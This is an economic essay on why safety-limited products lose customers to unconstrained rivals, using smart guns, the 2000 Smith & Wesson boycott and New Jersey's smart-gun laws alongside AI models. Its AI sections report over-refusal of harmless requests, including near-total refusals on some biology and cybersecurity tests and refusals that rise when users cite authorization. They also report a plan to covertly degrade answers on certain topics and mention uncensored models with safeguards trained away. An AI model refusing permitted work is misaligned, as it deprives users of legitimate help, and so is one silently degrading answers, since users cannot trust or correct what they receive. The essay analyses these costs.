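# Why safety-constrained products lose to unconstrained rivals and what this means for AI

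## How a safety limit changes what a buyer chooses

A safety limit is a feature that stops a product from doing something its user may want, in order to prevent harm. Manufacturers have built such limits into guns, cars, table saws and painkillers, and AI companies build them into AI models. A limit prevents harm only while people use the product that has it. Often they can instead choose an unconstrained rival, a product that does the same job without the limit. So how much harm a limit prevents depends on which product buyers choose when both are on sale.

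A mother of two teenagers wants a handgun for protection at home. She can buy a smart gun, which is designed to fire only for authorized users, or a standard handgun, which fires for anyone who picks it up. *Technologies of Violence* (Blocher and Buccafusco, 2025) puts the price of one recent smart gun at two to three times that of a standard handgun. Another buyer tests computer security for a small company and uses an AI model to write test code. The model refuses some of this work because it resembles an attack, while a different model, free to download, refuses almost nothing. Both buyers are weighing what the limit protects them from against what it costs them and what it stops them doing. If the security tester switches models, that is a defection, meaning a user's move from a product with a safety limit to an unconstrained rival.

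### Terms for the AI cases

A refusal is an AI model's answer that it will not or cannot do what the user asked. Some are hard to spot. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how to reduce mistaken refusals, told its human raters to count an answer as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted, or if it focused on risks and never addressed the request.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping a program. Training a model harder to reject harmful prompts tends to make it reject harmless ones with similar wording too. Explaining why a request is legitimate does not always help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more when the prompt invoked legal authority, and it cites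 a similar result from cybersecurity, where stating authorization raised refusals.

A closed model is one that users can reach only through its developer's service or a licensed host. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Most open-weight models also refuse some requests when released. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that has been altered, or trained from the start, to rarely refuse.

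### Whom the limit protects

An airbag is the clearest example of protection that goes to the buyer, because it protects the people in the car. It is a safety feature rather than a limit, since it doesn't restrict what the driver can do. When an AI model refuses to help forge an invoice, it protects whoever would have paid the invoice, not the user. A smart gun in a home with children protects both the household and outsiders, because a child in the house is less likely to fire it and a thief is less likely to be able to use it in a robbery.

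The private benefit, B, is the value the buyer puts on protection for herself and her household. The external benefit, E, is the protection everyone else gets, which nobody pays her for.

Markets handle B fairly well. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) gives the example of a chainsaw guard that costs $25 and saves its owner $100 in accident losses. If buyers understand this, they will pay the extra $25, and manufacturers will fit the guard even if no law requires it. In practice, Volvo has charged a premium for its cars, apparently because of their crash-test results and safety features. Cirrus became the best-selling maker of four-seat, single-engine aircraft in significant part because its planes carry a parachute for the whole aircraft.

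Nothing similar happens for E. A firm whose products injure strangers doesn't lose their business, because they were never its customers. *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2004) makes the same distinction, with guns among its main examples.

### The buyer's condition and society's

Someone who already uses the product with the limit will stay with it if

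B + S ≥ P + L

S is the switching cost, meaning the money, time and inconvenience of moving to another product. P is how much worse the limited product is than the rival in price or quality. L is lost use, the value of everything the limit stops the user from doing, including harmless things it blocks by mistake. All four need the same unit, such as dollars a month. P can be negative, and often is when the limited product is the better one.

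E appears nowhere in this. A considerate user might give strangers some weight, but the condition holds or fails for most people without them. For society as a whole, it is better that the user stays if

B + E + S ≥ P + L

The two conditions conflict when B + S is less than P + L by no more than E. In that range the user leaves, which leaves people worse off in total.

P and L need some care in society's version. When a patent lets the seller charge more than the product costs to make, part of P is a transfer from buyer to seller, not a loss to the two combined. When the buyer is a fraudster, L is the value of the fraud that the safety limit prevents. Hay and Spier leave open whether a criminal's gains should count toward social welfare, though most people would exclude them.

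S helps the limited product only after the user has it. The mother in the example owns no gun yet, so her S is zero. An owner with several ordinary pistols is harder for the smart gun maker to win over, because S now counts against the smart gun and the condition becomes B ≥ P + L + S. A good part of the market is in this position, since guns last for decades and, as Blocher and Buccafusco point out, some owners have a great many. S favors an AI company that limits its model and already has millions of users.

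Liability can give buyers a reason to want safer products. In Hay and Spier's model of a competitive market, buyers demand the right amount of safety if they must pay for the harm they do to others and have the money to do so. Buyers who lack the money demand too little safety, so manufacturers, who design for what buyers want, invest too little in it.

Businesses that build on AI models are in a partly similar position. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider selling to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with a customer chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency suffers the reputational damage or pays the penalty, so it has its own reason to want a safer model. Competition generally pushes such firms to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because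 its fees do not capture all of the gain. However, the paper assumes that extra safety work never makes the model less useful, so it leaves out most of what L represents. Its result therefore applies better to a chatbot that needs to stop giving bad advice than to one that turns away good customers.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a user sends 1,000 requests a month to an AI model, the model wrongly blocks 2% of them, and each blocked request was worth $1. Then L is $20 a month. Say B is $5, because the model also declines to run code that would damage the user's own files. Moving to the rival would take $300 of work on prompts and testing, or $25 a month over a year. The two models cost the same and are equally good, so P is zero.

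| Case | B + S | P + L | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 | $20 | Stays |
| Moving costs $180 (S = $15) | $20 | $20 | Only just stays |
| Moving costs $120 (S = $10) | $15 | $20 | Leaves |
| Moving costs $300, limited model costs $10 a month more | $30 | $30 | Only just stays |
| Moving costs $300, limited model costs $15 a month more | $30 | $35 | Leaves |
| Moving is free, limited model is worth $20 a month more | $5 | $0 | Stays |

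The user's choice also depends on the period over which they spread the cost of moving. Spread over two years, $300 is $12.50 a month, and the user from the first row leaves. Switching costs are therefore least likely to keep people who plan to use the product for a long time.

Claude Fable 5 gives some idea of how realistic 2% is. The AI company Anthropic released it in June 2026 with strict filters on cybersecurity and biology. When a filter flags a request, an older and weaker model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. On a set of economically useful tasks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, about 8% fell back, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions,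 according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026). By contrast, Anthropic reported that the model very rarely refused acceptable prompts about user wellbeing, bias and Anthropic's general usage policy.

An average hides how unevenly lost use is spread across users. If 4% of users lose half their requests and the rest lose none, the average loss is only 2%, but L is $500 a month for the affected users and zero for everyone else. No plausible switching cost would keep the affected users from leaving. The fallback reduces their loss somewhat. If the weaker model's answer is worth 70 cents, each flagged request costs the user 30 cents instead of a dollar.

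Developers can rarely raise E without raising L. On coding tests related to cyberattacks, Anthropic found that its Sonnet 5 model refused malicious requests much more reliably than the previous version but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 and accepted that its filters would still block some harmless work, though it says they do so less than Fable 5's did at launch. Anthropic does consider blocking harmless work a drawback, and wrote in the constitution it published for its models in January 2026 that an unhelpful answer is never trivially safe.

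There is less agreement about S and P. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that customers who connect their own software to a model can switch to a competitor particularly easily, and that even a 10% loss of performance from safety work might drive too many of them away. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter restrictions than its competitors and was less widely adopted, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways.

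Later price data suggest, however, that a developer with a clearly better model can make it a fair amount less useful before most customers leave. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled about 80% of traffic between May and September 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between models. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), while open ones cost $0.23. The paper describes this as about six times the price, but the two figures give a ratio of about eight. Open models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance, so customers were evidently willing to pay much more for the remaining 10%, for reliability, and to avoid rebuilding anything. These data don't refute Leike, who was comparing models of equal ability, and they compare closed models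 with open ones, not limited models with unlimited ones.

### When the harm moves with the user

Displacement is harm that moves to an unconstrained rival instead of disappearing. Let d be the share of users who leave because of the limit, h the harm prevented per user who stays, and a the added harm per user who leaves, both compared with selling the same product without the limit. Then the net gain per original user is

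(1 − d) × h − d × a

and it turns negative once d is greater than h / (h + a).

If a is zero, the people who leave do as much harm as they would have without the limit, so the gain shrinks as they leave but cannot fall below zero. This is roughly the case when someone passes over a smart gun for an ordinary pistol, because they would have bought the ordinary pistol anyway. If a equals h, the limit does net harm once more than half of users leave, and if a is three times h, it does so once more than a quarter leave.

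There are reasons to expect *a* to be above zero for AI. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and close accounts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that nobody can centrally monitor an open-weight model, and that users can switch off its external safety tools, train away its safeguards or add harmful abilities. A person who leaves a closed model over one refusal may therefore end up using an open-weight model that will comply with any request.

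Who leaves also matters a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has 1,000 users, ten of them fraudsters, and a new limit drives away only those ten. The model loses just 1% of its users, but h is zero because the remaining 990 were never going to defraud anyone. If each of the ten then does $200 more harm with an uncensored model, the limit has added $2,000 of harm and prevented none. Hay and Spier find a gain when a price rise drives harmful buyers out of a market, but their model has no rival product for those buyers to switch to.

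The opposite case is just as easy to describe. A lot of harm is accidental or done on impulse, by people who would never install a second model or buy a second gun in order to do it. For them even a small switching cost is enough, h is large and d is close to zero. (The formula counts only harm. A full account would also include what the people who stay lose in P and L, less what they gain in B.)

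### Misjudged protection

Buyers act on the B they perceive. Polinsky and Shavell expect them to overlook harms that are small, rare, hard to trace to the product, slow to appear or concealed. Buyers may also not know how much a new feature would help them, as with drivers who had never used a rearview camera.

For example, a parent's B for a smart gun depends on whether she thinks her children could get hold of an ordinary one. *Parent and Adolescent Reports of Adolescent Access to Household Firearms* (Salhi, Azrael and Miller, 2021) reports a survey of 280 pairs of parents and teenagers in homes with guns. About 70% of the parents said their teenager could not get to a gun without an adult's help. Of those parents' teenagers, 37% said they could have a loaded gun within an hour, and 22% said within five minutes. *Parental Firearm Storage and Their Teens' Perceived Firearm Access in US Households*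 (Hastings, Carter and colleagues, 2025) found that even where the parent reported keeping every gun locked and unloaded, 36% of teenagers said they could get and load one. Both surveys record what teenagers believe they could do, and some may be boasting or wrong. Still, a parent who trusts her gun safe will put B near zero, and a fair number of such parents are probably mistaken.

Salhi and colleagues suspect that some parents see a teenager's access to a gun as a benefit, or at least not as a risk, and some of the other 30% in the first survey may be among them. For those parents, a gun that won't fire for the teenager adds to L unless they register the teenager as an authorized user.

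Buyers can also overestimate a danger. Audi's US sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, and a government study later attributed the acceleration to driver error. L can also be hard to see. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed a plan to subtly degrade Fable 5's answers to prompts that seemed aimed at developing competing AI models, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes the immediate outcry. Users cannot tell how much a hidden limit like this worsens an answer, and may start to doubt the good answers as well.

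### Boycotts

The buyer's condition also assumes that the product is for sale and that nobody else cares what she picks. Neither was true of smart guns. Some gun owners object to anyone selling them, partly because they expect sales to lead to a mandate, a law requiring every seller to build in the limit. So even owners who would never buy a smart gun have a reason to punish the shops and manufacturers that offer one. Blocher and Buccafusco conclude that a small group of deeply committed buyers can change a market for everyone in it.

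Most of this political backlash falls on the seller, although the disapproval a buyer would face at the shooting range could be added to her side of the inequality. Imagine a shop that sells 1,000 ordinary guns a year at a profit of $100 each and could also sell 50 smart guns at a profit of $300 each, for an extra $15,000. If a fifth of its regular customers stay away in protest, it loses $20,000. It then makes sense for the shop to drop the smart gun, even though 50 people would buy one at the asking price.

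## Smith & Wesson's 2000 agreement and the boycott

In March 2000 Smith & Wesson, then the largest handgun maker in the United States, promised the federal government that it would build smart gun technology into its new models. Gun owners boycotted the company, its sales fell by more than a third in a year, and its British parent sold it cheaply. The boycott is weak evidence that gun buyers don't want smart guns, because Smith & Wesson had none to sell and most of its promises were about other things.

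### The lawsuits and the deal

New Orleans sued Smith & Wesson in October 1998, arguing that guns without locks or other safety devices had cost the city millions of dollars. Dozens of cities then sued various gun makers, copying the tactics that states had used against tobacco companies. Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement* recounts the talks that led to the 2000 agreement, drawing largely on the memoir of Andrew Cuomo, then head of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). In December 1999 Cuomo threatened another suit on behalf of the country's roughly 3,200 public housing authorities. One of his lawyers called five gun makers, and only Ed Shultz, Smith & Wesson's chief executive, agreed to talk. Glock's general counsel joined in February but dropped out in early March, partly because he thought smart guns were technically infeasible, while Shultz thought they were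 feasible.

Smith & Wesson signed the agreement on March 17, 2000. The company had 60 days to start shipping an external lock with every gun and 24 months to build in an internal one, according to the full text posted by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm (NRA-ILA, *Settlement Document*, 2000). The company also had to spend 2% of its yearly firearms revenue on "authorized user technology", meaning smart guns, and put that technology into all new designs within 36 months.

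Designs already in production were exempt unless the eight companies with the largest US gun sales all agreed to put smart-gun technology in all their guns. So Smith & Wesson could keep selling its existing revolvers and pistols to anyone who didn't want a smart gun, as long as at least one large competitor refused.

A large part of the agreement dealt with how shops sold guns. Smith & Wesson would supply only dealers who accepted a long list of duties. Dealers had to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance where they could get it, sell only to people who had passed a safety course or exam, and stay away from gun shows where any seller skipped background checks. A customer who bought two handguns could take one home and had to wait 14 days for the other. A five-member commission would oversee these rules, with three members chosen by the cities, counties and states that signed.

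In return, the governments promised to drop Smith & Wesson from their lawsuits and not to bring similar ones. The day after the signing, HUD (2000) also announced that Cuomo would direct the housing authorities to buy preferentially from gun makers that adopted the new rules. The mayors of Detroit, Atlanta and Miami-Dade joined him in asking local governments to do the same for their police. HUD said law enforcement accounted for more than a quarter of US firearms sales, so the preference looked like a substantial reward.

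### How the boycott worked

Gun Owners of America, a gun rights group, announced a boycott four days after the signing. Todd Woodard, editor of the gun review magazine Gun Tests, wrote in *Boycott Smith & Wesson?* that nearly 100 readers had contacted him about the deal and all of them attacked it. Woodard shared their anger but decided to keep reviewing and recommending Smith & Wesson guns because the magazine's job was to judge products, not politics.

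Accounts differ on whether the NRA started the boycott. Smoking Gun credits it with doing so, while Avi Selk's 2018 Washington Post article, *How the NRA nearly put Smith & Wesson out of business*, attributes the call to other gun groups. The NRA did give gun owners reasons to be angry. NRA-ILA's *The Smith & Wesson Sellout*, published on March 20, 2000, accused the company of making itself a "self-appointed arbiter of national gun policy" at the expense of dealers, other manufacturers and gun owners. It added that the deal disposed of only a third of the city lawsuits.

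The statement lists fourteen objectionable terms, including the 14-day rule, the safety test for buyers, the ban on dealers selling certain semi-automatic rifles, and a levy of 1% of revenue for a public campaign about the dangers of guns. Only one mentions smart guns, and it concerns the company's duty to support legislation and the development of the technology. James Jay Baker, the NRA's chief lobbyist, objected on more constitutional grounds in NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000), calling the deal an intrusion into the legislative process.

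Dealers had their own reasons to drop the brand. One clause obliged them to sell only firearms that met the agreement's design criteria, and no magazines holding more than ten rounds. Read literally, the clause required any shop that kept stocking Smith & Wesson to stop selling many other companies' products. In April the company published a much narrower reading, under which the main dealer duties covered only Smith & Wesson products. The Violence Policy Center, a gun control group, called the deal a sham because of that reading. It pointed out in *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) that the company had already been supplying trigger locks and working on smart guns.

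The clarification came too late to keep a major wholesaler and some retailers, which, according to Selk, had dropped the brand by the end of March. *Smith & Wesson*, an article in the shooting magazine *Handloader*, attributes the dealers' decision to resentment at a large British-owned company telling them how to run their businesses.

Customers could easily join the boycott, since Ruger, Glock and Beretta all made handguns for the same purposes and someone choosing their next gun could buy one of those instead. In the buyer's condition, P and L for a Smith & Wesson revolver were about the same on March 18 as on March 16, although the training requirement and the 14-day wait would have added to L in shops that applied them. The main change was that buying one now looked like support for the Clinton administration's gun policy.

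### Why no other gun maker signed

Rivals stood to pick up the customers that Smith & Wesson lost. They also had good reason to think the lawsuits would end without any concessions from them. By 2000, thirteen states had barred cities from bringing such suits, and George W. Bush, who had signed a law of that kind as governor of Texas, was running for president. Cuomo recalled that the other makers decided to wait for the election. By waiting, a company might get the same legal protection as one that signed, without immediately angering its customers.

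Glock considered signing because it worried about losing police contracts, but refused within days. Beretta's general counsel, Jeff Reh, gave his company's reasons for refusing in NRA-ILA's *Beretta Statement On The S&W Agreement* (2000). He saw the insurance requirement as a way to build up money for future plaintiffs, and feared that hundreds of local governments could sign later and then sue to enforce the terms. He also objected to giving a commission dominated by the industry's opponents a say over gun design and advertising. The statement is long and detailed but does not mention smart guns.

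The agreement addressed part of this problem. The clause about the eight largest companies would have spared Smith & Wesson from being the only one to convert its whole range. That protected the company from the cost of the technology, but nothing in the agreement protected it from being the only company that had made a deal.

### The damage

By June, Shultz conceded that the boycott was hurting the company and was one reason he planned to stop nearly all production for July (Miller, *Smith & Wesson President Admits Consumer Anger Hurting Sales*, 2000). Ruger overtook Smith & Wesson as the largest handgun maker that summer. In October, the company replaced Shultz and laid off about 125 people, 15% of its workforce (Associated Press, *Smith & Wesson to idle 125, cites slump, boycott*, 2000).

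In the Associated Press report *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet* (May 2001), company spokesman Ken Jorgensen put the drop in sales at roughly half. Later sources, including Smoking Gun, put it at nearly 40%. The audited accounts that the company's buyer, Saf-T-Hammer (2001), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission support the lower figure.

| | Year to April 2000 | Year to April 2001 | Change |
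|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $112.0 million | $70.7 million | −37% |
| of which abroad | $16.4 million | $15.1 million | −8% |
| of which in the US | $95.5 million | $55.6 million | −42% |
| Net loss | $0.2 million | $57.6 million | |

Jorgensen may have been thinking of the worst months, or of the number of guns sold. The net loss included a $29 million write-down of goodwill left over from the company's purchase in 1987. That is an accounting loss, but it reflects management's much lower expectations of future earnings.

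The sale price is also a bit misleading. Tomkins, the British parent, bought Smith & Wesson for $112.5 million in 1987 and sold it in May 2001 for $15 million to Saf-T-Hammer, a start-up with five employees that made gun locks. But the buyer also guaranteed $30 million that Smith & Wesson owed Tomkins, according to its first filing on the purchase (Saf-T-Hammer, 2001), so Tomkins stood to collect $45 million plus interest. The buyer also took on the lawsuits, and a London analyst told the Associated Press that the price reflected this. Tomkins had been looking to sell even before the boycott, if Baker's statement from March 2000 is right.

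The promised police orders did not make up for the sales lost to the boycott. By October 2000 federal officials had persuaded dozens of cities to prefer Smith & Wesson, but no other manufacturer had signed the agreement to get the same preference. Some had sued the government and several cities for restraint of trade.

I'd be surprised if even a well-run preference could have been enough.

Smith & Wesson's *Form 10-KSB* (2002), its annual report for the year to April 2002, puts law enforcement at about 15% of the company's handgun sales. If the share was similar in 2000, police orders brought in at most about $17 million a year and would have had to more than triple to replace the $40 million in lost US sales. The agreement also let police forces and the military buy guns without the new safety features if they certified a need. The preference therefore rewarded a company for signing but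 did little to create demand for smart guns.

### How much of this the boycott caused

Handgun sales were falling across the country at the time. One of Georgia's biggest gun shops told ABC News in May 2001 that its sales were down about 20% from the year before (*Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry*). People in the industry blamed falling crime and the change of president, which made gun owners less afraid of new restrictions and so less hurried to buy. Jorgensen said the whole industry was down, but Smith & Wesson was down more than the average company.

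If the Georgia shop was typical, Smith & Wesson's US sales would have dropped from $95.5 million to about $76 million without a boycott. They actually dropped to $55.6 million, 27% below that estimate. By this very rough calculation, the boycott accounts for about half of the fall. One shop is a poor guide to a national market, so the true share could easily be a third or three quarters. Still, a general slump would not by itself explain why Ruger overtook Smith & Wesson within months of the agreement.

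Smith & Wesson may have had problems unrelated to the boycott. Its sales fell by 28% in Europe and 34% in Asia, where buyers had little stake in American gun politics. Growth in Latin America and elsewhere mostly offset those drops, so total foreign sales fell by only 8%.

The boycott is strong evidence that gun buyers will punish a company for its politics, but weak evidence about how many of them would buy a smart gun. Smith & Wesson never brought one to market, so none of the boycotters had tried it and found it unreliable or too expensive. Their published complaints were mostly about the dealer rules, the commission and the alliance with Clinton. Fear of a mandate like the one New Jersey passed in 2002 may also have turned some owners against the company's smart gun promise.

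### After the boycott

Nobody enforced the agreement. By mid-2002 HUD, now under the Bush administration, had informally confirmed to Smith & Wesson that it would not try to enforce it, and the company maintained that the deal had never been legally binding. Nine of the eleven cities and counties that signed had lawsuits pending at the time, and none had dropped the company from its suit under the agreement. Courts had meanwhile dismissed several of the suits, including those brought by Atlanta, Bridgeport and Miami-Dade, against both Smith & Wesson and its co-defendants. The company had endured a boycott for protection that its rivals got without signing anything. It also warned investors that complying could still hurt handgun sales, "particularly because none of our competitors are bound by similar agreements".

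Smith & Wesson's smart gun research outlasted the boycott, although the boycott left the company with much less money for it. The company agreed with Remington in December 2000 to share the relevant patents, and it was still working on a prototype in July 2002. It spent about $1.9 million on new products in the year to April 2002, of which federal grants for the smart gun covered $1.3 million. The remaining $0.6 million was about half of what the 2% pledge would have required, given handgun sales of around $58 million.

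Colt is a less clear case. It took part in talks with New York's attorney general in 1999 but, like every manufacturer except Smith & Wesson, made no deal. It had also developed a smart gun prototype in the 1990s and abandoned it before bringing it to market. That resembles Smith & Wesson's experience, but Colt was a much weaker company with financial troubles, so it is unclear whether angry customers caused its withdrawal.

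Smith & Wesson's sales recovered slowly at first, to $76.5 million in the year to April 2002. HuffPost's *Smith & Wesson Broke Clinton-Era Gun Safety Pledge To Boost Profits* links the recovery to the broken promises, though the company also had new American owners and had started distributing Walther's popular pistols. The company also reconciled with the NRA. *What Happened When a Major Gun Company Crossed the NRA* (Childress, 2015) reports that in 2012 it began a four-year sponsorship of an NRA program, and that its chief executive joined the NRA's circle of million-dollar donors. Smith & Wesson's *2013 Annual Report* (2013) shows operating income of $132.8 million, more than the company's total sales in the year before the boycott.

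## New Jersey's smart gun law and its replacement

New Jersey's Childproof Handgun Law of 2002 mandated smart guns before anyone was selling one. Under the law, the arrival of a single model on the US market could have led to a ban on New Jersey shops selling almost any other handgun. The ban never took effect, and in 2019 the state replaced the law with a much milder rule that dealers must offer at least one approved smart gun. By then, even the original law's main sponsor thought it had held smart guns back.

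### What the 2002 law required

The state had already set aside $1 million for smart gun research, and legislators hoped that a guaranteed market would persuade manufacturers to finish developing the guns. The law, the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130*, defines a "personalized handgun" as one with built-in technology that "cannot be readily deactivated" and that allows only an authorized or recognized user to fire it. The permitted methods included fingerprint readers and radio tags. The attorney general also had to find that the gun met the manufacturer's reliability standard for its ordinary handguns, or the industry norm if the manufacturer had no standard.

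The ban would then have come about in four steps:

1. A manufacturer delivers at least one production model of a smart gun to a licensed dealer or wholesaler in any state. Prototypes don't count, and no customer has to buy the gun.
2. The attorney general, who must report on the matter every six months, reports that smart guns are available.
3. At the start of the 24th month after that report, the attorney general tells the State Police to draw up a list of approved smart guns. They have six months to do it.
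4. At the start of the sixth month after dealers get the list, the ban begins.

So the ban would have started 30 to 36 months after the attorney general's report, depending on how quickly the State Police worked, which is why accounts of the law disagree. *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide*, an NPR story on MPR News, gives 30 months, while a 2019 statement from the New Jersey Assembly Democrats gives three years. If the attorney general had approved a gun in November 2014, the ban would have begun between May and November 2017. Counting from the first delivery could add as much as six months, because the attorney general reported only twice a year.

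Once the ban began, licensed manufacturers and dealers could sell no handguns in New Jersey except smart guns and antiques. Breaking the rule was a crime. Residents could keep the handguns they already had, and shops could still sell rifles and shotguns.

The law exempted handguns for police officers, the military and competitors in certain shooting matches. A seven-member commission, with seats for two police organizations, would decide whether smart guns were good enough for officers, and the attorney general could then extend the ban to police guns. Until that happened, the law would have required residents, but not police, to rely on smart guns.

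### Why the trigger backfired

The law offered a captive market to anyone who could make a smart gun. It also gave opponents an obvious way to stop the ban, which could not begin until a smart gun reached a dealer. David Kopel, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute and a critic of the law, asked NPR who would want to sell a smart gun knowing it would impose a handgun ban on New Jersey.

The problem can be modeled as a short game. A maker decides whether to launch a smart gun, then a dealer decides whether to stock it, and then opponents of the mandate decide whether to boycott the dealer. The maker and the dealer each have to predict what the next player will do, so the game is easiest to solve by starting with the opponents and working backward.

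Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping ordinary handguns on sale in New Jersey is worth $5 million to the opponents as a group, and that a boycott costs them $50,000 in effort and inconvenience. Then the boycott is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a ban by more than one percentage point. Without the law, a boycott would only stop some strangers from buying a gun they like, and the opponents would gain little or nothing from that. The shop from the first section would earn $15,000 a year from smart guns but lose $20,000 in a boycott.

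| | With the 2002 law | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' gain from preventing the ban | $5 million | None |
| Cost of a boycott | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| What opponents do | Boycott | Nothing |
| Dealer's yearly result from stocking the gun | −$5,000 | +$15,000 |
| What the dealer does | Refuses | Stocks it |
| What the maker does | Doesn't launch | Launches if sales would cover its costs |

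Even if the captive market is worth millions to the maker, it has reasons not to pay a dealer $10,000 to put up with the boycott, a deal that could in principle leave both better off. The dealer's losses start at once, while the maker's reward is at least 30 months away and depends on the attorney general approving the gun and the legislature leaving the law unchanged. The maker would also have to share the market, since shops could sell any smart gun on the list. A competitor could let another company face the public anger and enter the market later.

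Big manufacturers had even less reason to be the first to sell a smart gun. A ban would have removed their ordinary handguns from New Jersey shops, and the 2000 boycott of Smith & Wesson had shown how much gun owners could cut a company's sales nationwide. The captive market was really attractive only to a newcomer with no ordinary handgun sales to lose.

The opponents' main weakness was that they had to stop every dealer in the country from accepting a delivery of smart guns, while the mandate's supporters needed only one dealer to accept. The opponents could make up for this by publicly punishing the first dealers who volunteered, to deter others.

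### The Armatix iP1

That is roughly what happened in 2014. The German company Armatix had developed the iP1, a .22 caliber pistol that works only near a matching wristwatch. A California shop and Engage Armament, a shop in Maryland, announced that they would stock it. MPR News reports that both shops were then flooded with angry calls and messages from people who considered the New Jersey law a violation of the Second Amendment. Andy Raymond, Engage Armament's co-owner, said he received multiple death threats. Both shops quickly dropped their plans.

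Raymond had wanted to reach people who did not own a gun, or did not want one at home, because their children might get hold of it. Those people would be new customers for a gun shop, but the safety gain is less clear, since such a household might otherwise have no gun at all. As far as the reports show, the callers objected to the effect a sale would have in New Jersey, not to the iP1 itself. The shops' retreat, like the Smith & Wesson boycott, is therefore a poor guide to demand.

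It also didn't settle whether the ban would begin, because that depended on delivery to a dealer, not on a sale. In May 2014 a local chapter of the Brady Center, a gun control group, sued to make New Jersey's acting attorney general publish the reports the law required, according to Courthouse News. The group wanted him to find that the iP1 qualified, which would have started the countdown to the ban.

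He published a report that November and found that it did not. *Attorney General's Report to the Governor and the Legislature* (New Jersey Attorney General, 2014) explains that anyone could fire the pistol if it was within 10 inches of the watch. A thief could take the watch, or grab the pistol and fire it while still close to the owner's wrist. The watch had a PIN code and a timer that could disable the gun, but once the gun was enabled, nothing limited its use to an authorized user. Because the attorney general rejected the design, he did not need to consider whether the iP1 was reliable.

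The decision fits somewhat awkwardly with the law, which names radio tags as an acceptable technology. Nearly any gun that recognizes an object, such as a watch or a ring, will fire for anyone else who has the object, so a strict reading of the attorney general's reasoning would exclude most such guns. The iP1 might have failed anyway, since the law required a lock that nobody could readily deactivate, and The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence, notes that magnets could disable the iP1's lock.

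### From a ban to a duty to stock one gun

The law's main sponsor, state senator Loretta Weinberg, had changed her mind by then. She admitted to NPR that the mandate was impeding smart guns, "the exact opposite of what we really intended to do." In 2014 she offered to repeal it if the NRA would publicly agree not to obstruct the technology. She said the NRA never replied.

Weinberg then sponsored a compromise, the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S3249*, which would have required shops to sell smart guns without banning other handguns. It passed, but Governor Chris Christie let it die without his signature in January 2016. He blocked the idea twice, according to the gun blog The Truth About Guns, and complained that Democrats wanted to make the state "as inhospitable as possible" to lawful gun ownership. His vetoes kept the far stricter 2002 law in force. His successor, Phil Murphy, signed a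 new version, *NJ S101*, in July 2019.

| | 2002 law | 2019 law |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the process | One delivery to a dealer in any state, then the attorney general's report | A state commission puts the first smart gun on its roster |
| Time until dealers must comply | 30 to 36 months after the report | 60 days |
| What dealers must do | Sell no handguns except smart guns and antiques | Offer at least one smart gun from the roster, take orders for the others and put up a sign |
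| Ordinary handguns | Off sale, with exemptions | Stay on sale |
| How well the gun must keep others from firing it | Only an authorized user can fire it | "Reasonably resistant" to anyone else firing it |
| Penalty for dealers | Criminal charge | Fine of up to $500, then up to $1,000, then a six-month license suspension |

An earlier draft would have let the State Police exempt some dealers, such as those with small inventories, and would have automatically exempted shops that sell no handguns. The final law dropped both exemptions. A dealer who sells out of smart guns has 21 days to order another.

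The new law gives people much less reason to keep smart guns off the market, because selling one no longer threatens anyone's choice of handgun. The old requirement took effect once a smart gun was delivered in any state, but the new one depends on a decision by a New Jersey commission, so a shop in Maryland can now sell smart guns without changing anything for buyers in New Jersey.

The commission started very slowly. The law called for appointments within six months, but Murphy did not announce its four public members until April 2021 (New Jersey Governor's Office, *Governor Murphy Announces Appointments to Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission*, 2021). Its approved minutes begin in January 2022. Attendance was also low. When the October 2022 minutes came up for approval in June 2023, only one person present had attended that meeting, so she moved and passed the motion by herself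 (Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission, *Public Session Meeting Minutes*, 2023).

At that same June 2023 meeting, the commission adopted nine standards. Its *Performance Standards and Qualifying Criteria Resolution* (Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission, 2023) takes the first three from the law: the gun must resist being fired by others, its technology must be permanent, and the technology must not be easy to deactivate. The gun must also not go off when someone mishandles it, and must not deform as it fires. Three more standards cover legal compliance, honest marketing and the manufacturer's licenses. None of the nine limits how often the gun may fail to recognize its owner, the failure that worries gun owners most. The commission could still cover this in its testing rules, which it had not yet written.

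The last standard gives manufacturers a veto, because a gun can be listed on the roster only if its manufacturer, or an authorized distributor or dealer, applies or consents. A month earlier, The Trace had asked whether the commission could list a gun that nobody had submitted, and neither the attorney general's office nor Weinberg could give a clear answer.

The roster still appears to be empty. The New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's undated web page *Personalized Handgun Authorization Commission (PHAC)* names no approved gun and describes the commission's listing process as still in development. Biofire, whose smart gun Maryland approved for sale in December 2024, said in 2023 that it would never apply in New Jersey because it opposes mandates.

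### How much the law explains

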